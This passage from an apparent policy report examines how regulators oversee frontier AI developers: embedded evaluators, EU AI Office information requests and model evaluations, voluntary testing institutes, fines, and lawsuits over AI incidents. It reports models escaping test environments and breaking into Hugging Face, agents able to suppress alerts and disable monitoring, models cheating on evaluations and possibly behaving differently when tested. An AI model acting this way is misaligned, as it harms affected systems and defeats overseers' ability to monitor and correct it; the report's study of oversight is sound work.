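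Public targets would help more if officials could observe the harm often enough. They might soon notice a rise in ordinary cyberattacks, but catastrophes are rare. Suppose the companies under a strict regulator have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a lenient regulator have a 3 per cent chance. The chance of no catastrophe in five years is

strict regulator: 0.99^5 ≈ 95 per cent

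lenient regulator: 0.97^5 ≈ 86 per cent.

Both would most likely have a perfect record, even though one group was three times as dangerous. The lenient regulator would also be cheaper and might attract more customers in the meantime.

The Gujarat experiment is evidence against letting companies choose who checks them, since auditors reported more honestly when the researchers took away that choice and rechecked the auditors' work. Hadfield and Clark could fairly reply that Gujarat's auditors had no pollution targets to meet. For catastrophic risks, though, a licensing authority would need to inspect the private regulators' methods and repeat some of their tests, because it could not wait to judge them by results. It could also set minimum standards for all the regulators, leaving them to compete on speed, price and better tests.

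Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would need some of the same scarce experts as developers and auditors, but far fewer than an agency that audited every developer itself.

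### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for a long period, so it can follow training as it happens and talk to the engineers. An evaluator that sees only a finished model is much less likely to find a problem before the developer has invested heavily in the release.

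OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, the four organisations may see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents.

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
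- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and correct faults.

Anthropic does not appear to have announced comparable agreements under its own pledge.

The access that OpenAI describes goes well beyond what most evaluators had a year earlier, and some of it matches level 2 or even level 3. But each organisation has a limited task, closer to evaluating a model or reviewing particular safeguards than to auditing the company. None is assigned to check whether OpenAI followed its whole safety framework or whether the framework is adequate.

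Goodfire differs from the others because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. If it helps repair a model, it should not later certify that the model is safe. California's ban on auditors reviewing their own work would prevent such certification in a covered audit.

OpenAI says the agreements also support its commitments under the White House accord. The accord calls for an outside assessment of whether the company's controls work, so OpenAI will need someone to combine the findings and identify what none of the four evaluators examined. OpenAI also chose the evaluators itself, and they have reason to want the arrangement to continue. Publishing the contracts would let outsiders see whether the evaluators can pursue a problem beyond their original task, and whether OpenAI can delay or edit an unfavourable report.

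## How regulators gather their own evidence

If a public authority relied on the evaluators OpenAI has hired, it would depend on the company for both the evidence and the choice of who interprets it. To check either, the authority needs its own evidence. The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers to collect such evidence, and the Commission has used them since August 2026. British and American testing institutes have been testing models for longer, but they usually need the developer's consent.

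### From informal talks to a recall

The AI Office first seeks information by talking with developers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not sufficient. The talks began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce the duties, and developers risked little by withholding information. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an official's complaint that larger providers were hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming.

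The next step is a request for information. *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documents the Act requires and any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a violation first. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information needed and set a deadline.

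If a developer's answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. For example, if a developer replies that its model gives no serious help with biological weapons but sends only a one-page summary of its tests, officials could run their own tests. They can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, without first requesting information. In both cases, they must consult the AI Board.

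The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to ask for a model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what they tested, because a developer who saw the tests could prepare the model for the next round.

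Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It can require measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Most of the safety duties are in Article 55, which is missing from this list. A developer could therefore argue that officials must evaluate its model before they order more safeguards, even if its own documents already reveal a gap. A withdrawal has no such condition and only has to be "necessary and appropriate", so the text oddly appears to set a stricter test for ordering safeguards than for ordering a withdrawal.

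Many cases may end before the Commission issues an order. If a developer offers during talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the developer breaks the commitment.

The Commission can skip most of the sequence and order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation. This is close to refusing a licence, except that officials have to discover the danger and make the case themselves.

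| Step | What triggers it | What the company can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | Officials want to clarify how a company complies | It can decline to share information, at the risk of a formal request |
| Request for information | Officials need information to assess compliance, or the scientific panel asks for it | Whether the questions are necessary and fit the stated purpose |
| Evaluation of the model | Earlier answers were insufficient, or officials are investigating a systemic risk | The independence and qualifications of outside experts; the decision requiring access |
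| Order to comply, reduce risk, restrict or withdraw | The measure is necessary and appropriate; for risk reduction, an evaluation has raised serious concern | The grounds for the measure and whether it is proportionate |
| Interim measures | Urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation | The urgency and the evidence |

A recital to the Act gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's product-surveillance law (SpringLex, 2024). These include being told the reasons for a measure and normally having at least ten working days to respond before officials impose it. A developer can also ask the EU's courts to annul a binding decision, but suing does not automatically suspend the decision. Before any fine, the developer has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings.

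### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first requested information under Article 91 about three weeks after its powers began. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates the requests to 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), while a law-firm article on Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date must be wrong, because on 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn the following weekend, which probably explains the 29 August date.

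Lawyers also disagreed about whether companies had to answer. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and companies may ignore a simple request in EU antitrust cases, as White & Case's *European Commission imposes first ever fine for incomplete reply to information request* explains. The AI Act has a similar voluntary version for certain AI systems. Article 91, however, covers models and says the provider "shall supply" the information, so companies had to reply. Virkkunen had also told the European Parliament that requests would become "mandatory" in August, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It is less clear how soon silence could lead to a fine. Euractiv describes a second request as a necessary step before a fine, but Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, treats refusing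 a request as punishable on its own.

The requests went to two groups. The first was developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they protect their models and physical infrastructure to stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because officials had already been in close contact with them.

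According to Euractiv, the second group contained more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives the same figure for all the requests together, so the total is uncertain. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), but the Commission did not name them.

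By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the models that had broken out of their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained that both companies had reported incidents, but officials had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, better questions will be of limited help, because companies can't report incidents that their own monitoring missed.

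As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a formal proceeding, an evaluation or an order against any developer. Virkkunen told ECO only that an investigation was possible, though some press reports described the November questions as one, as in Punto Informatico's headline *Commissione europea avia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

A proceeding over these incidents would raise the question of whether the Act covers models that are still in testing, as these were. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Under that reading, officials could investigate an escape but could not inspect the test environment beforehand, when an inspection might prevent it.

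### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department and has tested frontier models since 2023. Its staff examine whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and whether it might escape human control. They also try to defeat each model's safeguards. No statute gives the institute access to a model before release, so it relies on agreements with developers.

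Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to let it test their models in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. CAISI focuses on dangers to national security and develops voluntary standards. The administration also expects it to help American companies compete, which could make it less willing to publish bad news about them.

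Developers can give such institutes more access than customers get. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had let the British institute test versions of its products with some safeguards removed and read a safety monitor's internal reasoning. CAISI tested the company's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and found that an attacker could combine two security flaws to take over the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day, although CAISI had no legal power to require it to.

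They could do so because the developer wanted the flaw fixed. Neither institute can make a company hand over a model, delay a release or publish a result. A developer that expects an embarrassing finding can offer a weaker version, allow only a few days or refuse altogether. Refusing carries some risk, since governments are customers and the press may notice, but the risk falls if several developers refuse.

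Officials can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, because they can download them. In 2025 CAISI used its own computers to test models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that agents using the most secure of these models were on average 12 times more likely than agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI would still have needed DeepSeek's cooperation to learn the results of the company's own tests or what safeguards protected its unreleased models.

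Some developers may be more open with a body that cannot punish them, as pilots are with NASA. This is a good reason to keep a voluntary testing institute even after a country passes a binding law. But the country should not rely on voluntary testing alone, because an authority that depends entirely on consent will have the least evidence about the least cooperative developers.

### Staff and money

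The institution with the strongest powers does not have the most testers.

| Body | Staff or money | Main work with frontier models | Legal right to test a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (2026) | Supervises providers, reviews their reports, handles incidents | Yes, under Article 92 |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff, about £66 million a year (2025) | Tests models and researches safeguards | No |
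| CAISI | Up to $10 million from Congress (2024) | Tests models and develops voluntary standards | No |
| California's emergency office and Government Operations Agency | No clear public figure | The first receives incident reports and risk summaries; the second will register auditors | No |

These figures give only a rough idea of the workload, since the bodies have different jobs and the years differ. If the code's safety chapter applies to between 5 and 15 providers, as its drafters expected, the AI Office has roughly three to eight safety staff for each. A provider may have several models, and the same staff must read the reports, follow up incidents and answer questions about the code. Most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which is useful for the incidents of 2026 but would be less so for judging a test of biological risk.

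CAISI's $10 million would pay for at most ten of the moderate audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, which cost $1 million or more each, and CAISI has other work to fund. A developer can spend more than $10 million on a single training run.

The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the AI Office, which can draw on a scientific panel of 60 members. Mätzler reports that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, choosing them from a standing list or directly from the panel.

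Regulators may struggle to find experts without ties to the developer. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. This would count against the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, and it shouldn't, because few other organisations have comparable experience. But as developers hire more evaluators, fewer without conflicts of interest remain for the regulator. An authority could avoid this by paying some specialists a retainer to stay free of such contracts.

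SB 53 gives California officials no right to test a model, so for now they mainly need people who can read a risk summary and notice what is missing. The state's Attorney General can use general investigative powers to demand documents, but a subpoena for test records would not give the state a running model or anyone able to test it. If the Legislature adopts the November plan for verification organisations, the state will need enough experts to question those organisations' findings, though fewer than it would need to produce the findings itself.

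### Whistleblowers, business customers and computing records

Officials cannot easily request a document they don't know exists, so a tip can help them even if it proves nothing by itself. For example, an employee might tell the AI Office that a developer ran a biological test twice and reported only the better result. The office could then use Article 91 to request both sets of results by date, and the developer would have to produce them or give a false answer.

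The Office has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints from anyone. Their value depends on who feels safe using them. Many of the people with the most useful knowledge work in California, where EU protections probably don't reach them and SB 53 doesn't cover reports to officials in Brussels. An anonymous channel helps, but a developer may still guess the source if, for example, only five people attended the meeting described in the report.

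Businesses that build products on someone else's model can also supply evidence. Article 89 of the AI Act gives them a right to complain to the AI Office if they think the model's provider has broken the rules. A company that sells software to hospitals might notice that a model began to give dangerous answers after an update, or that a safeguard described in its documentation doesn't work. The company sees thousands of real uses rather than the sample of artificial ones that an evaluator sees. If the Commission opens proceedings because of such a complaint, it must hear the business before closing them.

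These businesses are imperfect witnesses. They depend on the provider for a product they may not be able to replace quickly, so they might prefer to raise problems privately rather than complain formally. Some also compete with the provider and could exaggerate. They also can't see models that a developer uses only internally, which is where the escapes of 2026 began.

Records of computing use can reveal activity that nobody outside has seen. A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and leaves traces in the developer's job schedules, its cloud bills and its data centre's electricity use. Officials can estimate how long a run should take by dividing its training compute by the speed of the chips:

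time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved).

Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40 per cent of that speed in practice. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take

10^26 ÷ (20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 145 days. If the developer claims that a model took only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the run should have lasted about 43 days. Schedules showing that the same chips worked on it for five months would give officials a good reason to ask for an explanation.

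There may be an innocent explanation, such as repeated crashes during the run or the use of the chips part of the time to answer customers' questions. Computing records show how much work a machine did and roughly when, but little about what the resulting model can do. They are therefore most useful for finding undeclared models and checking whether a developer has crossed a legal threshold.

Regulators have only patchy access to cloud companies' records of large computing jobs. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request information from a model's developer, but doesn't clearly extend to a separate company that rents computers to the developer. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded, told officials to collect reports on large computing clusters as well as large training runs. A law could require cloud companies to keep records of very large jobs and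 produce them on request, at fairly low cost. Officials would need only the customer's identity, the dates and the number of chips, so the law wouldn't have to make cloud companies inspect what their customers were computing, which they could reasonably object to.

### Why a test may not settle compliance

Suppose the AI Office tests a model and finds that it gives serious help with a dangerous pathogen, although the developer had reported that it did not. This result alone may not prove a violation. The developer might have tested carelessly, which would breach its duty to evaluate the model. Or officials might have used a technique that nobody knew when the model was released, in which case the developer may have done everything the law required. To tell which happened, officials need the developer's earlier test records as well as their own result.

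A reassuring result is at least as hard to interpret, because it depends on how hard the testers tried. Imagine that a certain attack gets past a model's safeguards once in every 100 attempts, on average, and that each attempt is independent. The chance that testers see at least one success is

in 10 attempts: 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10 per cent

in 500 attempts: 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99 per cent.

A team that tried ten times to bypass a safeguard would probably report that it held, but a criminal with an automated script could try 500 times in an afternoon. When the British institute compared two models released about six months apart, its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way past the biological safeguards of the first and more than seven hours for the second. The second was better protected, but a two-hour test would have missed the way past its safeguards.

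Scoring can matter even more than effort. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cases in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the estimates robust.

The right way to count cheating depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do a programmer's job should treat cheating as failure, because an employer would. Someone worried about cyberattacks might count it as success, since much of hacking is finding unintended ways round barriers. If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 100 hours, whether it covered GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on the scoring rule. Regulators should therefore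 choose a rule that suits the danger they are testing for, and fix it before they see the results.

Models may behave differently when they detect a test, so good behaviour in an evaluation is weaker evidence than it appears. Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed official laboratory tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars on ordinary roads in 2014 and found emissions many times above the legal limit. Volkswagen admitted the deception the following year. The AI equivalent of a road test is evidence from actual use, such as incident records, customer complaints and the developer's monitoring data, with personal information removed.

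Test results, like audit findings, can become outdated after a model's release, and users may discover methods that the testers didn't know. The Commission can evaluate a model at any time while it is on the market, but with about 40 safety staff it cannot repeat every test after every update. It could instead keep a small set of tests ready, run them without warning on the version that customers use, and begin a full evaluation when the results change sharply or an incident suggests that the developer's tests missed something.

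## Setting penalties and responding to violations

When an authority has evidence that a developer broke a rule, it must decide how severely to respond. Developers will learn to hide problems if it fines every small lapse, but a company that cares only about profit can ignore an authority that never does more than send friendly letters. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) advises regulators to start with persuasion and become stricter only if a company fails to cooperate.

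A regulator can arrange its responses to violations as a pyramid, with the mildest at the base. It first tries persuasion, then sends a warning letter, then seeks civil penalties and, if those fail, criminal ones. After that it suspends the company's licence, and as a last resort revokes it. Most cases should end at the base, and the regulator should return to milder measures once the company starts to fix the problem.

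A regulator often can't tell at first whether a company broke a rule by mistake or because it decided that doing so was worth the risk. Persuasion takes little effort and is a fair response to a mistake. Even a company that broke the rule deliberately may cooperate early if it expects to end up worse off by resisting, but it has to believe that the regulator would go as far as closing it down. Closure is so drastic that a regulator with no other serious sanction may never use it, so the penalties between persuasion and closure matter too.

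Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argue in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that escalating enforcement one step at a time is risky when a single violation could be catastrophic, so a regulator may have to start near the most severe sanctions. If a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that gives serious help with biological attacks, a warning letter will probably arrive too late.

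### The steps that existing laws provide

The table lists the sanctions in four laws, from mildest to most severe.

| Step | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Informal only | Informal only | Informal only | Compliance dialogues |
| Binding order to fix a safety problem | None | None | None | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
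| Stopping a model | None | A ban on operating without a filed disclosure statement | The same as New York | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Revoking a safety licence | No such licence | No such licence | No such licence | No such licence |

California's enforcement ladder has the most missing steps. Under *California SB 53* (2025), the Attorney General must sue to obtain a fine, and the maximum does not rise for repeat offenders. The law does not provide for formal warnings or orders to fix weak safeguards. Whistleblowers can get a court order against retaliation, but it does not require any fix to the model. In November the state's Government Operations Agency proposed a power to shut down dangerous models in emergencies, which would add a step at the top of the ladder but none in the middle.

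New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. This appears to be a stronger final sanction, but it enforces only a paperwork requirement. The New York State Senate's text and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* set a specific penalty of only $1,000 for each day that the statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information, plus any fees owed.

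All three states limit their main fines to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but these laws set no fine for breaking either rule. Officials would have to use another law to act against violators.

The state laws also do not define what counts as one violation. Suppose a large developer's framework promises tests for 20 named dangers, and the developer skips them all. California's maximum penalty would be $1 million if a court treated this as one failure to follow the framework, but $20 million if it counted each missing test.

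*Article 101* of the EU AI Act allows fines only if a provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies whether the provider broke a safety duty, gave officials misleading information, refused them access to a model or disobeyed an order, so providers have a reason to cooperate with investigations as well as follow the rules. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

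The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for companies with annual turnover below €500 million, since 3% of a larger turnover is more than €15 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine exceeds a full year's turnover, although the Act also requires fines to be proportionate.

The EU therefore has nearly the full range of enforcement measures, from mild to severe, but nobody knows how willing the Commission would be to use the most severe ones. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks rely on would hurt them as well as the developer. An order that disabled one dangerous function, or stopped the developer from taking new customers, would be easier to carry out and therefore a more credible threat.

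### What a fine means to a large company

Consider a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, or about $137 million a day.

| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| New York or Illinois, one year without a disclosure statement | $365,000 | About 4 minutes |
| California, one violation | $1 million | About 10 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, a later violation | $3 million | About 32 minutes |
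| EU, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | About 11 days |

New York's 2026 amendments to the RAISE Act cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to the AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Even the original $30 million maximum would have equaled only about five hours of this company's revenue.

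Whether a fine deters a violation depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose the developer's framework requires more safety tests, which would delay a release by 30 days and cost 10% of that month's revenue:

cost of delay = $50 billion × (30 ÷ 365) × 10% ≈ $411 million.

A company that cared only about money would compare this with the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A single $1 million fine never outweighs the delay, even if the company is certain to pay it. A fine of $1.5 billion does so once

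chance of a fine > $411 million ÷ $1.5 billion ≈ 27%.

The chance of a fine depends on several uncertain events. If officials have a 50% chance of discovering the missing tests, an 80% chance of then proving negligence, and a 60% chance of then imposing a fine, the overall chance is 24% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6). The company would gain slightly on average by skipping the tests, even though the maximum fine is 1,500 times California's. Hiring people who can detect violations may therefore deter violations as much as raising the fine.

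The 27% figure also assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine. With a fine of $500 million, the chance would have to exceed 82%. Rapid growth weakens the EU penalty because the Commission calculates it from turnover in the previous financial year. If the company earned $25 billion that year, the maximum falls to $750 million and the necessary chance rises to about 55%. However, the company's lost profit may be smaller than its lost revenue. If the delay saved the company half of that $411 million in running costs, a 14% chance of the original $1.5 billion fine would be enough.

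This calculation leaves out repeated violations, for which fines could add up. California would have to impose 411 maximum fines to match the cost of one delay. New York or Illinois would have to impose 138, because fines after the first can be three times as large. But if the company gains $411 million from each rushed release and pays only one or two fines each time, its profit grows with each release. Repeated violations are more likely to be noticed, though, and a judge or regulator is likely to be less forgiving.

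Damage to the company's reputation could easily exceed the fine. If customers responded by spending 1% less over a year, the developer would lose $500 million, more than it saved by skipping the tests. Victims and investors might sue as well. Some managers also believe in the tests, fear losing their jobs, or worry that their best researchers will leave. A small fine can still help these managers by giving the safety team a legal argument against a rushed release. But it does little to restrain a company whose leaders have already decided that the delay costs too much.

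The structure of the fines can also discourage honest reporting. Suppose a Californian developer must report an incident, and the report would reveal that it had broken its own framework. If it reports, it pays $1 million for that breach. If it hides the incident and officials find out, it pays a second $1 million for not reporting. Hiding the incident therefore costs less on average if the chance of discovery is below 50%. In New York, if a court treated the failure to report as a later violation, the total would be $4 million, and hiding the incident would cost less only if the chance were below 25%. An authority could encourage reporting by promising a much smaller fine to companies that promptly report their own violations.

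### Enforcing a promise through other laws

A company's voluntary promise can become enforceable, even if no legislature adopts it as a rule, when the company uses it to win customers, puts it in a contract or repeats it to investors. To enforce it, the government or the injured party has to show that the company misled someone or broke an agreement.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in the United States. It generally treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. If a developer advertised that outside experts test every model before release, but released three models without such tests, the FTC would have a fairly clear case. Its case would be much weaker if the developer had only promised to "take safety seriously". The FTC would also have to show that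 the promise mattered to customers' decisions, which may be harder for a promise about biological weapons than for one about privacy. SB 53 avoids that problem because its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk doesn't depend on how they affect customers.

Penalties under consumer-protection law can also escalate. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it seeks an order against the company and can then obtain penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook, for example, accepted an FTC order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

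These laws punish companies for deception, not for changing their minds. If a signatory of the White House accord falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, the FTC could call the announcement deceptive. The FTC would have a much weaker case if the company openly said that it no longer planned to hire one.

A contract can bind a company more firmly, because the company usually can't change it alone. A hospital buying access to a model could require the developer to follow a named version of its safety framework, and could sue if the developer didn't. Governments can do the same when they buy AI services. An authority can also ask for commitments when a company needs its approval for something else. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes a binding agreement that OpenAI signed in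 2025, when Bonta cleared its restructuring. The agreement required OpenAI to keep an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. Few companies need such approval, so these agreements can't replace a general law.

Securities law prohibits false or misleading statements to investors about facts that matter to an investment. In 2022, Boeing agreed, without admitting or denying the findings, to pay $200 million to settle federal charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. A frontier developer could face a similar case if it told investors that it reliably contained its models while its engineers were reporting repeated escapes. Securities law would compensate investors for their losses but would not directly help the people whose systems the models entered.

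### The FTC's 2026 investigation

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Technology leaders had signed the voluntary White House accord the day before (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) cites reports that the investigation had already been under way for months.

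On 15 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, and some marketing and privacy materials. Investigators could then compare what the companies told the public with what they knew. A source told Axios that the FTC also planned to seek testimony from the companies' top executives and to send demands to other AI companies later.

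A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and this investigation has produced no publicly known finding or penalty. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as aimed more at American industry leadership than at regulation. His role there is a reason to watch how he handles the case, though it doesn't show that he would go easy on the companies.

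### Enforcement so far

No fine under SB 53 is publicly known, and the dispute over whether OpenAI broke its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 does not appear to have led to one. New York and Illinois cannot yet impose fines because their frontier AI laws do not take effect until January 2027. No EU fine against a provider of general-purpose AI models is known.

California has instead gone to court under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be offline and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Bonta claims OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the attack one of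 80 known incidents. Press accounts of the suit do not mention a claim under SB 53.

The older laws let the state ask for remedies that SB 53 doesn't provide. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he alleges. Giving up profits would come closer than a $1 million fine to matching the gain from a rushed release. But breaking the rule would still be profitable on average if a company expects the state to catch it only some of the time and, at worst, make it hand back the gain.

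Bonta took several steps before suing. He announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. His office said OpenAI had still not answered "detailed questions" about the incidents by the time he sued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This process resembles the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite describe, except that a court makes the final decision and may take years to do so.

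OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It also says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the dispute. Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may publish less if they see such disclosures used against them.

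Other states have sued over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida was the first, on 1 June 2026, and sued both the company and Sam Altman personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, along with damages, surrendered profits and a court order. The maximum per violation is a hundredth of California's under SB 53, but a deceptive statement to many customers might count as many violations. About 41,100 violations at $10,000 each would cost more than the 30-day delay in the earlier example. Eight state attorneys general filed another consumer-protection suit in October.

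### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

Besides using the threat of lawsuits, a legislature could offer developers protection from some claims if they meet a safety standard, as Dean Ball proposes for developers that join a licensed private regulator. This protection may attract companies that would fight a compulsory rule, and could be worth far more to them than avoiding a $1 million fine. It could also spare a careful developer from paying for a crime it could not realistically have prevented.

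However, a protected company has less reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 2%. It reduces the expected damage by $30 million (3% of $1 billion), so a company that would have to pay for the accident has a reason to buy it. A company that has met the standard and is immune from claims saves $20 million by leaving the safeguard out, and the victims bear the extra risk. Limiting the protection to accidents that cause less than $500 million of damage, an option that Ball accepts, would give the company a reason to buy the safeguard in this case.

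A company's protection from liability should depend on what others have checked. Granting immunity to developers for following their own frameworks would reward them for writing weak ones. The case for immunity is stronger if an independent body has judged the framework adequate and repeated some of the tests, though the standard may still lag behind new dangers. California's verification law, SB 813, stops short of granting immunity. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois leave existing legal remedies in place, although New York's expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

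Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has capped what American nuclear operators must pay after an accident and, in return, required them to carry insurance. Since 1975 it has also made all operators share the cost of a large accident at any one plant, and about $16 billion is now available in total. Critics call the cap a subsidy, because the public would bear much of any greater loss. But victims would have a fund to claim from, which Ball's plan does not guarantee, and each operator has a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. Frontier developers could accept a similar bargain, though insurers would struggle to set premiums without any record of catastrophic AI accidents.

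## Dividing enforcement among several governments

Several governments can regulate the same conduct by a frontier developer. California and the EU already regulate OpenAI, and from 1 January 2027 it will also have to report incidents to New York and Illinois. Australia is planning its own law after the Medicare incident, and Congress is considering a bill that could displace large parts of the state laws.

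### Duplicated paperwork and conflicting duties

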